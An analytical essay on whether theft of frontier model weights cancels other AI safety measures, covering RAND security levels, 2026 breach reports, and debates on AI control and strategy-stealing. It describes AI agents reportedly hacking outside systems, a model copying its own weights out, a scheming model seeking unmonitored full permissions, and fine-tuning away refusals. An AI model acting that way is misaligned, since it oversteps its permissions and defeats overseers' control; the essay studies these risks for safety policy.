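# The argument that stolen model weights cancel all other AI safety measures

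## Model weights, weight theft and the safety measures at stake

Model weights are the learned numbers that make up an AI model. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep the weights of their most capable models private. Customers use those models over the internet through software the company controls, and many of the companies' safety measures depend on this arrangement. Someone who copied the weights could alter the model and run it on other machines without going through the company's software.

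Some people who work on the risks of AI conclude from this that safety training, usage monitoring, company commitments and perhaps even research on giving models good aims protect people only while the weights stay secure. Security would then act as a multiplier on the value of every other safety measure, and a theft would reduce that value to nearly zero. The argument has no established name; "multiplier argument" is a descriptive label.

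### What a thief gets

To generate text with a language model, software splits the input into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns them into lists of numbers and passes those through many layers of multiplication and addition. The weights are the fixed numbers used in these calculations. The last layer gives a probability for each possible next token; the software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Before training, the weights are random and the output is noise. Training adjusts the weights gradually until the predictions are good, and later rounds of training shape how the model answers people. The same weights store the model's knowledge, its skills and its tendency to refuse certain requests.

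The American research organisation RAND (2024), which interviewed 32 experts for its study of weight security, estimated that the weights of frontier models, meaning the most capable of their time, took up terabytes, and expected them to grow. A trillion weights at two bytes each take up two terabytes, which fit on a portable drive and can be sent over a connection of one gigabit per second in about four and a half hours. The size still helps a defender, because an unexplained transfer of terabytes is easier to notice or block than the loss of a short document. If a developer capped outgoing traffic at one megabyte per second, the same transfer would take 23 days.

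RAND names only two other things a thief needs to use a stolen copy of the weights. One is the architecture, the layout of the model's layers, which the thief may be able to infer from the weights themselves. The other is computing power for inference, which means running the finished model. In 2024, RAND estimated that inference cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens, or roughly 750 words. The thief avoids the cost of training, which was reportedly $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. However, holding two terabytes of weights in memory takes 25 AI chips of 80 gigabytes each, which is far beyond a laptop but little obstacle for a government or a company with a data centre.

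Altering the model takes the same access. Fine-tuning, which trains an existing model further on a small amount of data, can add or remove behaviour. The file has no technical barrier around the numbers that produce refusals, so anyone who can edit it can try to change them. People already do this to models whose weights are public. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* describes "abliteration", a way of removing a model's safety constraints, and quotes Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor at New York University, who calls the safeguards on such models "effectively meaningless".

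### How a capability reaches others

Weight theft means copying a closed model's weights without the developer's permission, whether by intrusion or through an insider. RAND counted 38 types of attack that could contribute to it, including exploiting unpatched software, bribery and armed break-in. A successful thief has the exact model. But a frontier model's abilities can also spread without weight theft, and the multiplier argument matters less if theft accounts for little of that spread.

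A developer may publish a model's weights so that anyone can download them. RAND researchers saw no further value in guarding particular copies of such open-weight models. Some people defend open release partly on safety grounds. When OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, Hugging Face staff used open-weight models to help investigate, according to CBS News, because the safeguards on leading closed models had wrongly treated the investigation as an attack. Chinese developers have adopted open release on a large scale, and the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that their models were already widely used across the American economy.

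Distillation, the training of one model on the outputs of another, does not require access to weights. OpenAI has accused people associated with the Chinese company Moonshot AI of a distillation campaign that began on 1 July 2026. In one technique, according to OpenAI's account in Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Accuses Kimi Operator China's Moonshot AI Of Copying AI Model Reasoning*, the operators copied encrypted reasoning out of one conversation and asked the model in another to decrypt it and write it down, without breaking any encryption or compromising a database. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026) reports that in September three American agencies accused six China-based firms of large-scale distillation from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok. Distillation produces a different model with some of the original's ability. RAND nonetheless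 lists it among its 38 attacks because its study covers "mimicry" of weights as well as copying. The distinction between distillation and copying weights matters because securing the weight file does not stop someone from collecting the model's answers.

Attackers can also steal algorithmic secrets, the unpublished methods a company uses to train or run its models. RAND points out that an architecture is a far smaller piece of information than the weights, that many more employees need to know it, and that an engineer can memorize it. Several incidents in 2026 fit this route better than they fit weight theft. Infobae's *Hackearon a Anthropic en 12 horas* (2026) reports that three researchers from a firm called Hacktron AI got into OpenAI's internal code repository in July, in under 72 hours and for less than $3,000 in AI usage. In October the FBI arrested an OpenAI engineer accused of hiding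 a recorder in a television in the executive meeting room. Later that month the start-up Cathedral gained access to meeting transcripts and internal messages about Anthropic's most advanced models in less than 12 hours. A hidden microphone can pick up a conversation about how to train the next model, though it can't copy two terabytes of weights. The listener would still need chips, data and time to use what they heard.

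A model might also copy its own weights to machines outside the developer's control. This would require no human thief, and the model would start out inside the developer's systems, perhaps with permission to run code there. The outcome may also differ, because after an ordinary theft much depends on what the thief wants from the model, whereas a model that has copied itself out acts on whatever dispositions its training left in it. International Business Times' *OpenAI's Models Were Already Breaking Rules* (2026) reported that the OpenAI agents in the Hugging Face attack ran code on 41 of that company's production servers and also broke into OpenAI's own systems, where they gained access to hundreds of stored secrets. A model trying to copy itself out would probably need that kind of access, and would then still have to move the weights.

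### Where safety measures sit

How a theft affects a safety measure depends first on whether the measure is built into the weights. Alignment, the effort to give a model the aims and dispositions its developers intend, works by shaping the weights. So does safety training, which teaches a model to refuse harmful requests and behave as intended. Developers can also leave dangerous material, such as detailed work on pathogens, out of the training data so that the model never learns it. A thief who takes the weights also takes the results of all this work, though those results may not last in the thief's hands.

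Other measures, called deployment safeguards, operate outside the model, on the developer's own servers. They include monitoring, input and output filters, and account bans. Anthropic, for instance, banned and reported accounts after it found Claude being used "in ways that could support biological weapons development", and CBS News attributes the discovery partly to Anthropic running its models on a closed system it oversees. The weight file doesn't include the filters or the monitoring staff, so a stolen copy comes without them.

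A third group consists of the developer's internal policies, its public commitments about when to hold a model back, and staged release, in which a few trusted users get access before everyone else. These measures bind the company that adopts them. The remaining measures operate outside the developer and apply no matter who holds the model. They include laws against misuse, export controls on AI chips, and the checks that some sellers of synthetic DNA run on their customers' orders.

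Many protections work in several places at once. A chatbot that declines to explain how to culture a pathogen may do so because of safety training in the weights, while a filter around the model catches the cases that training missed, and a company policy required both before release. Weight security is not a separate category here because in the multiplier argument it is the factor applied to the other measures. In practice it overlaps with deployment safeguards, since RAND's security scale calls for monitoring and blocking suspicious queries from its third level upward.

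### The five security levels

RAND defines each level by the attacker that a system at that level should stop:

- SL1: amateurs, including hobbyist hackers and people who launch untargeted mass attacks.
- SL2: professional but opportunistic attackers, who make a moderate effort or pick no particular target.
- SL3: cybercrime syndicates and insiders, along with well-resourced terrorist groups and industrial spies.
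- SL4: the standard operations of leading state-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies.
- SL5: the few operations to which the world's most capable states give top priority.

Each level includes the protections of those below it. The levels below SL3 don't cover employees with legitimate access and bad intentions, and RAND calls insiders one of the biggest risks to a system at SL2. The standard is also weaker at the top of the scale. A system at SL1 to SL4 can "likely thwart" its attackers or most of their attempts, while at SL5 it need only be plausible that the system can, and RAND judged SL5 unattainable in 2024. The experts largely agreed about the lower levels but not about the upper ones. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation.

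### The public record of theft

American politicians spent much of 2026 asking whether anyone had taken, or could take, a frontier model's weights. In April Senators Grassley and Banks wrote to nine AI companies, asking among other things how many people had privileged access to the weights and whether the company believed it could robustly secure them against Chinese attackers (Office of Senator Banks, 2026). The same month Yusuf Mahmood of the America First Policy Institute told a hearing that the country was "not in a position to safeguard our model weights" if the Chinese Communist Party decided to steal them, according to the House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats.

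Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on that committee, followed with letters dated 30 September to the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI. Reuters broke the story, and its reporter Alexandra Alper writes in *Un responsable démocrate de premier plan demande aux entreprises spécialisées dans l'IA*, the French version of her article, that Khanna asked for data on every known attempt by China or another hostile actor to gain illicit access to weights, and for an account of each company's defences. Khanna wrote that a theft by a hostile non-state group could endanger all of humanity, and that one by China could erase the American lead in AI with a click. Alper notes that companies have reported many cases of distillation, but that there are few known cases of stolen weights.

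The clearest of those few are leaks. RAND counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time had irreversibly leaked: a language model from Meta in March 2023 and one from the French company Mistral in January 2024. A more recent incident is harder to classify, because access to a model doesn't prove that anyone copied it. In early October 2026, intruders breached Fireworks AI, which runs models for other companies, and in some cases reached "partially created" models, according to UNN's *Nvidia-backed startup Fireworks AI hacked for the second time in several weeks*, which relays Bloomberg's reporting. Anthropic said that Cathedral never got to its weights. No theft of a leading laboratory's closed model seems to have come to light in the weeks after Khanna's letters.

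A theft of model weights may never become public. Copying leaves the original in place, so the developer may not notice, and if it does, the public usually has to rely on it to disclose the theft. In 2026, AI agents from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta hacked outside systems. The Next Web observed that each incident became public because a company involved disclosed it, and that no regulator caught any of them. The known break-ins at AI companies are also skewed toward those the intruders report. The blogger thezvi noted in *AI #192* that friendly testers had carried out most of the important hacks so far. Such testers have good reason to report what they find, unlike an intelligence service, which would want to keep a break-in secret. Many of the national security experts whom RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of the well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public.

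How much an empty public record lowers the probability of a theft depends on how likely a theft is to become public. Let *p* be the probability, before looking at the record, that a theft has happened, and *q* the probability that such a theft would by now be public. If the record is empty, the probability of a theft falls to *p*(1 − *q*) / (1 − *pq*). With an illustrative *p* of 30 per cent, an empty record lowers the probability to about 4 per cent if *q* is 90 per cent, but only to about 26 per cent if *q* is 20 per cent. A high *q* fits thieves who would publish the weights, sell them widely or demand a ransom, while a low *q* fits a state that runs its copy in secret. An empty record is therefore weakest as evidence about the attackers that SL4 and SL5 are meant to stop.

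## The case that nothing else matters once weights leak

Zach Stein-Perlman stated the strong form of the multiplier argument in a few lines on LessWrong, an online forum where people debate AI risk. He wrote that securing model weights is underrated for AI safety, even though people already rate it very highly. In his view, if the leading lab can't stop critical models from leaking to actors who will deploy them carelessly, "approximately nothing else matters".

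He left "critical" undefined, but the claim only makes sense for models that could cause a catastrophe if run carelessly. It doesn't cover a weak chatbot or a leak to someone who would run the model as carefully as its developer did.

### Safe to deploy and safe to steal

Stein-Perlman divides safety techniques by what a careless new owner would do with them. He thinks such an owner is unlikely to reverse alignment or, maybe, unlearning, which is training meant to remove particular knowledge from a finished model. Other techniques are ones that the owner would undo or that only work when someone runs the model in a particular way. He puts harmlessness training (the kind that produces refusals), deployment safeguards, and AI control in this group. AI control is research on how to use a model safely even if it is trying to subvert its developer.

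Whether a safety technique trained into the weights is lost after a theft depends on whether the thief has a reason to remove it. Refusals are copied along with the weights, but they count among the lost protections because a thief who wants help with a weapon has a strong reason to train them away. The same thief has no reason to make the model less reliable at following orders.

He adds that building a critical model that would be safe in a thief's hands is much harder than building one its developer can safely deploy. A developer can combine several imperfect protections, watch how people use the model, fix weaknesses after someone finds them and, as a last resort, switch the model off. None of this helps with a stolen copy. Its safety has to come from the weights alone and hold against someone who can edit them and try again as often as they like.

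Anyone who publishes a model's weights faces the same problem. In a 2026 paper on the risks of open-weight models, Bengio, Hadfield-Menell and their co-authors write that such models can be "modified arbitrarily, used without oversight, and spread irreversibly". They list 16 open technical challenges and find little research on safety tools made for open-weight models.

### The argument in steps

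Stein-Perlman asserted his claim more than he argued for it. Dan Braun, in *In which worlds would AI Control prevent significant harm?*, a LessWrong post of October 2024, set out the reasoning. Braun works on interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model. When he raised security with other people in AI safety, they often agreed that it was a problem and that someone should work on it, then added that it didn't really affect their own work. He thought it did, and took AI control as his example. Without the details specific to control, the argument goes like this:

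1. A model that could do great harm without safeguards is also very capable in general, so the states with the best hackers will spend heavily to steal it.
2. For the next several years, its developer won't be able to stop a top-priority operation by such a state.
3. The thief will run the model without the developer's safeguards, or with much weaker ones.
4. Run that way, the model can do the harm that the safeguards were there to prevent.
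5. The safeguards will therefore prevent little of that harm unless someone secures the weights first.

Braun's own version also covers the theft of enough insights to reproduce a model, so guarding the weight file would not be enough to address it.

The first premise links a model's danger to its appeal to thieves. *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024) is an interview with Nevo, whose team at RAND wrote its study of weight security. He describes weights as the product of several expensive things: computing power, a huge body of training data and the developer's accumulated technical improvements. Someone who steals the weights gets the benefit of all these without paying for them.

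Some motives for stealing weights are more convincing than others. In *Why Steal Model Weights?*, Dave Banerjee doubts that a thief could make money by selling public access to a stolen model, because a state such as Russia lacks the chips to compete with OpenAI on price. He also expects the weights to reveal little about how the developer trained them. He sees more value in stealing an unreleased model that the developer is using to speed up its own research. If that model made AI research five times as fast, a lagging country that stole it could get the same speedup. This supports the premise for a few of the most advanced models, but gives less reason to expect a major operation to steal a model released last year.

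The evidence that developers can't stop such an operation comes mainly from people who work on security. In *Security*, a 2025 talk on data centres and weights, Lisa Thiergart guessed that most leading labs were finishing SL2 and moving into SL3, with a few starting on SL4 and some well below that. She had to guess because labs don't publish their levels, and her estimate is now well over a year old. Thiergart co-leads a group of about 40 people who want American labs to have the option of SL5 within three years. In his essay series *Situational Awareness*, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner cites an unnamed security expert who thought China could probably steal the weights of a human-level AI, even after a private crash programme to secure them, if it made the theft its top priority. The expert thought that getting the probability into single digits would take something like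 a government project.

Insiders add to the difficulty. Nevo doubts that the head of a leading lab could name 50 employees whom they were at least 98 per cent sure wouldn't steal the weights. Even if 50 people at that 98 per cent level had access and each decided independently, the chance of at least one theft would be about 64 per cent (1 − 0.98^50). This result depends heavily on the 98 per cent figure. At 99.9 per cent, the chance falls to about 5 per cent, and giving fewer people access lowers it further.

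Theft may still be preventable, and the multiplier argument would be weaker if it weren't. In *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer*, Miles Brundage uses "security doomer" for someone who thinks that nobody can protect AI systems from sophisticated state attackers, or that doing so would slow research too much to be worth it. Brundage disagrees and thinks weights are worth protecting. If the doomers were right, security work would have nothing to multiply, because no amount of it would keep the weights safe. The argument is strongest if developers are unready now but could become ready with effort. Jeffrey Ladish took that position in his February 2024 talk, *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*. He called the problem "quite solvable" because, unlike alignment, it needs no new fundamental science.

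Nevo and Thiergart largely agree on the third premise, the loss of safeguards. Nevo told Rodriguez and Harris that monitoring the developer's interface no longer matters once a thief runs the model independently, and that a thief can fine-tune away the guardrails added in training. Thiergart makes the same point about safety fine-tuning, and adds that the developer loses control over who uses the model and for what. The loss of monitoring is certain, but the claim about guardrails depends on how easily a thief can remove them, which experiments can test.

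### When Braun thinks the work still helps

Braun grants that control research would prevent significant harm in the coming years if at least one of five conditions held:

- Models that scheme against their developers turn out not to be capable or dangerous enough to attract a top-priority theft.
- Only organisations that can repel such a theft develop them. Braun thinks this rules out current developers for at least several years.
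- The research does no direct good for now, but matures in time for developers who can protect their models.
- A stolen model does harm, but less harm in total than if the developer's own copy had also broken loose. He considers this much weaker for models that could threaten humanity's existence.
- The thieves run strong enough control measures themselves and don't misuse the model.

Commenters on the post disagreed about whether a state would meet the last of these conditions. A government that steals a scheming model has a selfish reason to contain it, since it doesn't want to lose control of the model either. But Braun's condition also requires the government not to use the model against its rivals, and it has no comparable reason to refrain from that.

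Braun also mentions an objection to control research that a theft would strengthen. If control makes dangerous models seem manageable, it may encourage companies to build them. If one were then stolen, the research would have helped create the stolen model, and its net value could be negative. Another commenter pointed out that the same objection applies to other safety strategies.

After comments from readers, Braun revised *In which worlds would AI Control prevent significant harm?* so that his argument covered any approach that combines a raw model with a real effort to operate it safely. His examples include monitoring and scalable oversight, which is research on how people can supervise AI systems whose work they can't easily check. One commenter went further and said the argument applies to any safety scheme that costs something to operate or is difficult to implement. This extra cost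 or delay is often called the safety tax. A thief in a hurry may skip such a scheme even when the developer has published full instructions.

A calculation shows why people describe security as a multiplier. Suppose that safeguards would prevent 80 per cent of the expected harm from a model while its weights stay secure, and none of it after a theft. If the weights have a 25 per cent chance of staying secure, the safeguards prevent 20 per cent of the harm on average. Perfecting the safeguards would raise this to 25 per cent, whereas instead doubling the chance that the weights stay secure would raise it to 40 per cent. The numbers are invented, and the assumption that safeguards prevent no harm after a theft is the strong claim itself. The commenter who generalised Braun's argument accepts that security is a huge factor, plausibly more important than technical safety work done in advance,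 but thinks that control could still avert disaster after several thefts.

### Promises a thief never made

Company commitments bind only the company that makes them, so they don't restrain a thief, even though they don't depend on any technique the thief could remove. Suppose a developer promises to withhold any model that could help a novice make a biological weapon until it has safeguards that work. It finishes such a model and keeps its promise, but a foreign intelligence service copies the weights from its servers. The promise doesn't bind that service, and the staff, customers and regulators who can hold the developer to its word have no such power over a foreign spy agency.

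Keeping a promise not to release a model might make it a more attractive target, since Banerjee points out that unreleased models are the most valuable to steal. Security commitments are an exception, because a company that promises to reach SL4 before training a model of a certain capability, and does so, makes theft less likely.

A theft can also make it harder for a developer to keep its own promises. In the discussion under *In which worlds would AI Control prevent significant harm?*, the commenter who raised the safety tax argued that poor security makes any sizeable tax hard to bear, including slowing down. Bearing it would then take substantial coordination or much more aggressive action by the American government. A developer that promised to pause at some threshold did so expecting to be ahead, and it gives up far more by pausing once a rival has the same model.

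### Aligned models

Stein-Perlman's exception for alignment exempts a large part of safety research from the argument. If a thief doesn't want to reverse a model's good aims, the work of instilling them still protects people after the theft. Two replies to Braun suggest that even this protection needs secure weights. One commenter wrote that "safety-by-alignment kinda requires good security too". Another said that Braun's argument also counts against working on alignment techniques.

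This other commenter gave two reasons. The theft of an aligned model might lead almost at once to a war fought with AI. It might also create competitive pressure that forces the developer to move on to more powerful models that are less likely to be aligned. Another reply in the same discussion added that the spread of aligned systems is itself an existential danger once they can almost improve themselves without human help.

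In both of the commenter's examples, the stolen model can be perfectly aligned. A model that faithfully does what its operator wants will do so for a general planning an attack. And aligning one model doesn't guarantee that the developer will succeed with the next, especially if it has to build that one in a rush.

Alignment that makes a model serve whoever operates it is likely to survive a theft and help the thief. A developer could instead train the model to refuse to take part in aggression no matter who operates it, but then the thief has a reason to remove that disposition along with the model's other refusals. The training protects people only if it is hard to undo.

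### The lost lead

Aschenbrenner's case centres on the fear of a forced race. In *Situational Awareness*, the scenario that worries him most is that China steals a model that can do the work of an AI researcher just before such models set off an "intelligence explosion", a period in which AI systems rapidly build better AI systems. Even if China had been far behind until then, it could use the stolen model to automate its own research straight away, and the American lead would vanish.

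He values the lead mainly for the time it gives a developer. A lead of one to two years leaves a reasonable margin for safety. The developer could spend an extra six months on alignment research, direct its systems towards defences against newly invented weapons, or give human decision-makers time to think. He sees no room for any of this in a lead of one to two months. A developer that starts 18 months ahead and spends six months on alignment is still a year ahead, but one that starts six weeks ahead finishes four and a half months behind, and may expect its rival to have skipped the work.

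The United States could therefore win such a race and still run enormous risks along the way. Aschenbrenner uses this point to answer people who think America can tolerate leaks because it will out-build its rivals. He concludes that "basically nothing else" on national competition or AI safety will matter unless security improves soon.

The argument works only if the leader would use its lead to make its AI safer. Aschenbrenner expects that a responsible American project would take precautions and that the Chinese Communist Party might well skip them, but he offers little evidence for either. A developer that would have raced anyway loses no safety margin in a theft, because it never meant to slow down for safety. The scenario also requires a model whose weights would be useful to a thief without the recipe behind them. Aschenbrenner wrote in 2024 that securing weights didn't matter much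 yet, since stealing GPT-4 without its recipe would do little for China. He was more worried about algorithmic secrets at that point.

### Three claims often run together

Within a few paragraphs, Aschenbrenner writes that protective measures "are for naught" if a terrorist or rogue state can steal the model, that a theft would remove the margin for safety, and that weapons invented by AI would spread to dozens of rogue states. People who defend the multiplier argument often treat these claims as if each implied the others, but any one of them can be true without the other two.

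Theft can cancel a developer's safeguards without ending its lead. Suppose a terrorist group steals a model that is good at biology, trains away the refusals and runs it unmonitored. The developer's protections do nothing about that copy, but the group can't train a better model, so nobody has to race it. This is close to what worries Nevo most. When Rodriguez and Harris suggested to him that newer models would soon surpass a stolen one, he replied that he didn't much care how capable the company became a few months later if someone could still use the old model for something terrible.

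A developer with a lead over its rivals has time to be careful. If a rival state steals the developer's automated AI researcher, that lead is gone, even if the state also copies every safeguard and the safeguards keep working.

**Theft is harmful in itself.** A government could steal an obedient, well-aligned model and use it to fight a war it would otherwise have avoided. This could happen even if every safeguard against misbehaving models worked and no one was racing to build the next model.

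Only the claim that theft cancels safeguards makes security a strict multiplier, meaning that a safeguard's value is proportional to the chance that the weights stay secure. The loss of time most reduces the value of precautions that take a lot of time or resources. A safety technique that takes almost none loses much less value, and it may be worth more in a race than before.

If theft is harmful in itself, preventing it is worthwhile, but the benefit adds to the benefits of other safety work rather than multiplying them. Suppose a theft would lead to a war whether or not researchers had aligned the model. Security then prevents the war, alignment prevents the harm a misaligned model would have done, and each is worth having without the other. Nothing else would matter only if the war were so destructive that alignment had almost nothing left to save. The commenter who extended Braun's argument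 to alignment claimed only that a theft brings "substantial risk", which is a much weaker claim.

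## The case that security is one factor among several

One commenter on Stein-Perlman's post calls his claim "somewhat overstated". The commenter agrees that people underrate weight security and thinks it may be the most important thing to work on "on current margins", meaning that an extra dollar or hour would do the most good there, given what people already spend on each kind of safety work. Other work could still matter under this view, even after a theft. Stein-Perlman expects little to be worth doing once a careless actor has a critical model, while the commenter expects a contest that the careful side might win.

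### Competing with a careless thief

The main hope in the reply is that the safety tax could become very low. Careful developers could then "just do full competition". They would accept some rogue AIs, run their own systems almost as hard as a reckless rival would, and compete with the rogue AIs for power. The writer adds that careful actors who start with most of the world's computing power might, on average, keep that share of power.

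A thief who steals a model's weights doesn't get the developer's chips, so the developer may still be able to run far more copies of the model than the thief can. Suppose careful developers own 80 per cent of the world's AI chips, thieves own the other 20 per cent, and everyone runs the same model. If precautions use a tenth of the careful developers' capacity, the developers still do 72 units of useful work for every 20 the thieves do. If precautions use four-fifths of it, the developers do only 16 and fall behind.

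The tax does more damage if it also slows the careful developers' growth. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the thieves' resources double every year. If the careful developers' resources grow by 80 per cent a year, a four-to-one advantage lasts about 13 years, but if they grow by 50 per cent, it lasts less than five. Starting with more chips gives the careful developers time, but it doesn't let them sustain a heavy tax indefinitely.

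Careful developers might also have better models. *Open Questions On Open Weights*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, puts the best closed models about six months ahead of the best open-weight ones and expects that gap to last. It therefore argues that the threat of a takeover by open-weight models would be limited if the big companies learned to control their own systems. This argument is weaker for stolen models. In the discussion of Stein-Perlman's post, a participant wrote that a bad actor with a leaked model would always be behind the developer, and someone replied that thieves could take the weights as soon as training ends. The thief's model would then match the developer's, and the developer would pull ahead again only by training a better model and keeping that one secure.

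A larger share of chips or a better model helps less if attacking is much easier than defending, and the reply offers hope only if this imbalance is not "too bad". A group with one per cent of the world's computing power doesn't need to win any competition if it can use that power to start a pandemic. In a passage quoted by the commenter Max Ra, Steven Byrnes, who writes about the safety of brain-like AI, gives reasons to expect such an imbalance. Out-of-control systems can steal resources, manipulate people and institutions with lies, and cause wars, pandemics and blackouts. Well-behaved systems, by definition, can't use these methods. Out-of-control systems also don't have to get many different human actors to agree on a plan.

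Defenders may get some practice against weak opponents before they face strong ones. *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* suggests that misaligned models could act before they are strong enough to succeed, because a model that expects its developer to replace it may prefer a small chance of success to none. Early failures would give people time to improve their defences. But a government or terrorist group with a stolen model usually has no similar pressure to act early and can wait until it is ready.

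### The strategy-stealing assumption

The hope that careful actors can keep their share of power rests on an idea from AI alignment research. In *The strategy-stealing assumption*, Paul Christiano (2019) assumed that for any strategy an AI with bad aims could use to influence the long-run future, a group of people of similar size has a matching strategy that would win them about as much "flexible influence". This means resources and power that they can later use for whatever they want. For example, if a rogue AI could grow rich by founding companies, people with equally good AI systems could too. On this assumption, people who start with four-fifths of the resources should end up with roughly four-fifths of the influence.

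"Stealing" here means imitation, not the theft of weights. The name comes from a proof about games such as noughts and crosses, in which an extra move never hurts. Suppose the second player had a strategy that always won. The first player could make any opening move and then follow that same strategy, as if they had gone second. Both players would then be certain to win, which is impossible, so the second player has no such strategy. The proof doesn't show the first player how to play.

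Real conflicts are messier than noughts and crosses. One commenter on the assumption imagines a rogue AI whose best plan is a single first strike that nobody can block. People could strike the AI first in the same way only if they already knew it existed.

Christiano said in the discussion under his post that he meant it as an assumption for the sake of argument. Wei Dai raised several doubts there, including that people can't imitate a strategy they don't understand, and that an AI that respects its user's mistakes will do much worse for that user than one that correctly understands the user's goals and pursues them with superhuman skill. Christiano answered that a helpful AI wouldn't need detailed orders and could follow a broad wish, such as to make money for its user and keep the user in control of it. Wei Dai suspected that Christiano was relying on a narrow idea of what users want when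 he argued that such an AI would be safe, and on a much broader one when he argued that it could compete, and they didn't resolve this.

They also disagreed about how much a small disadvantage would matter. Christiano accepted that an AI that cares more about the distant future than most people do might gain a one-time advantage in shaping it. Wei Dai replied that even a one-time loss could remove much of the future's potential value. Christiano also worried that people might hand their resources to a badly aligned AI because it seemed like a good idea at the time.

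A further difficulty is that strategy-stealing works best when one side's loss is the other side's gain, and in a war both sides can lose. One critic of the assumption illustrates this with a game between two players, A and B. Each values its own victory at 3 and mutual ruin at 0. A values a victory by B at 2, while B values a victory by A at 0. A moves first and can surrender, pass, or press a button that gives it a 60 per cent chance of winning and a 40 per cent chance of ruining both players. If A passes, B gets the same options. If both pass, each has a 50 per cent chance of winning.

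A's best move depends on what B would do. Pressing is worth 1.8 to B (60 per cent of 3) and passing is worth only 1.5, so B will press if it gets the chance. A can foresee this, so passing is worth 1.2 to A, since it leads to a 60 per cent chance of a victory by B. Pressing first is worth 1.8 to A and surrendering is worth 2, so A surrenders. A has the same weapon as B and the first chance to use it, but it would rather lose than risk ruin. Careful developers could be in A's position if a reckless government had stolen their model and both sides had the means to destroy each other.

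The philosopher Joe Carlsmith has asked whether good values can compete, even if people solve the technical problem of alignment. He worries about "locust-like" value systems, which seek growth and power for their own sake. People who also care about beauty or preventing suffering spend some of their resources on those things, so they may fall behind.

This suggests that owning most of the chips may not be enough for the careful side to keep most of the influence, though it doesn't show that the careful side would lose. Much depends on how reckless the thief is. Doubts about strategy-stealing also strengthen the case for security. Wei Dai wrote that if the assumption fails, it would make more sense to seek a lead large enough to stop badly aligned AIs from arising, or to get governments to coordinate on stopping them. A developer whose rivals keep copying its best model will struggle to build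 such a lead.

### When China already has the model

The commenter who raised the safety tax in the discussion of Braun's post described a case in which safety work is still useful after a theft. In this scenario, China has stolen a powerful model and is using it heavily. The American developer still has its own copy and keeps using AI control because it fears the model might scheme against it.

The theft weakens one reason for control. The developer gains less by stopping its own copy from escaping, since another copy is already outside, although it may still want to avoid further spread. But the developer also wants useful work from the model, for instance on security or alignment research, and needs to know that the model hasn't sabotaged that work. It also wants to stop the model from gaining power inside the company, for example by arranging to run without monitoring and with full permissions.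 The theft makes neither concern less important, and the commenter thinks both would still matter if the weights were on a public download site.

In the next step, the United States and China agree to slow down and to stop their copies from escaping. China doesn't have to be good at control in any other respect. The agreement lets the developer keep up its precautions for a while. The developer uses the time to put "huge amounts of AI labor" into finding a less burdensome and more reliable way to align models, and could also make the case for a stronger agreement. The commenter adds that if control adds little burden and AI progress is slow enough, the developer might finish the most important work before its rivals can train much more powerful models. That version doesn't seem to require an agreement.

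The agreement is the weakest part of the scenario. The United States would have to trust a government that has just stolen from an American company, and neither side could easily check how well the other had contained its copy. The scenario also becomes much less plausible as more people get the model. Banerjee thinks a government is unlikely to publish stolen weights, partly because revealing the theft would harm it diplomatically, but that activists might publish them for ideological reasons. Nobody could then negotiate an agreement with everyone who downloaded them. *If we solve alignment do we die anyway* extends the worry to AIs that faithfully obey their owners, and predicts that a growing number of them will be able to improve themselves unless someone prevents it.

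Braun was partly persuaded. He said he had probably underestimated how much control a developer needs to get useful work out of a model that schemes. A thief wants useful work too, so the thief is more likely to adopt control measures, though Braun didn't want to put much weight on this hope. Someone else suggested that developers publish their control techniques and code, and publicize why they use them, so that anyone who steals a model can keep it contained. This would take little effort, and more of the protection would survive a theft. It wouldn't help against a thief who wants to cause a catastrophe, and the person who suggested it named North Korea and skilled individual hackers as thieves to worry about.

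The scenario makes it hard to argue that theft always makes safety work worthless. It doesn't show how much of the work's value usually remains after a theft. The commenter who proposed the scenario called such a world "obviously a dismal situation".

### What security multiplies

Nobody in these discussions wrote the argument down as a formula. The one below is new, and deliberately simple. It uses four quantities, each between 0 and 1:

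- *m* is the share of the harm from a model that other safety measures would prevent while the weights stay secure and nobody else has the same capability.
- *t* is the chance that someone steals the weights and runs the model carelessly.
- *r*, the survival share, is the fraction of the other measures' value that remains after a theft.
- *q* is the chance that careless actors get the same capability without a theft, for example by training their own model. (It has nothing to do with the *q* used earlier for the chance that a theft becomes public.)

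If theft and spread by other routes are independent, the chance that neither happens is (1 − *t*)(1 − *q*). In that case, the other measures prevent their full share of harm, *m*. Otherwise they prevent only *r* × *m*, on the assumption that they lose as much value when a rival builds the capability as when it steals it. Averaging over the two cases gives *V*, the share of harm that the other measures can be expected to prevent:

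*V* = *m* × [*r* + (1 − *r*)(1 − *t*)(1 − *q*)]

Stein-Perlman's sentence is about a lab that can't stop leaks, so *t* is 1 and the formula reduces to *m* × *r*. He is right if *r* is close to zero. But the other measures are worth almost nothing today only if *t* is actually close to 1. If *r* and *q* are both zero, the other measures keep half their value when *t* is 0.5, and less than a twentieth only when *t* is above 0.95.

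The table assumes that the other measures would prevent 40 per cent of the harm if the weights stayed secure (*m* = 0.4). The last two columns compare the effect of cutting the chance of theft by ten percentage points with the effect of raising *m* by ten points.

| *r* | *t* | *q* | *V* now | Gain from ten points off *t* | Gain from ten points on *m* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
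| 0 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.02 | 0.075 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.025 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.01 | 0.0625 |

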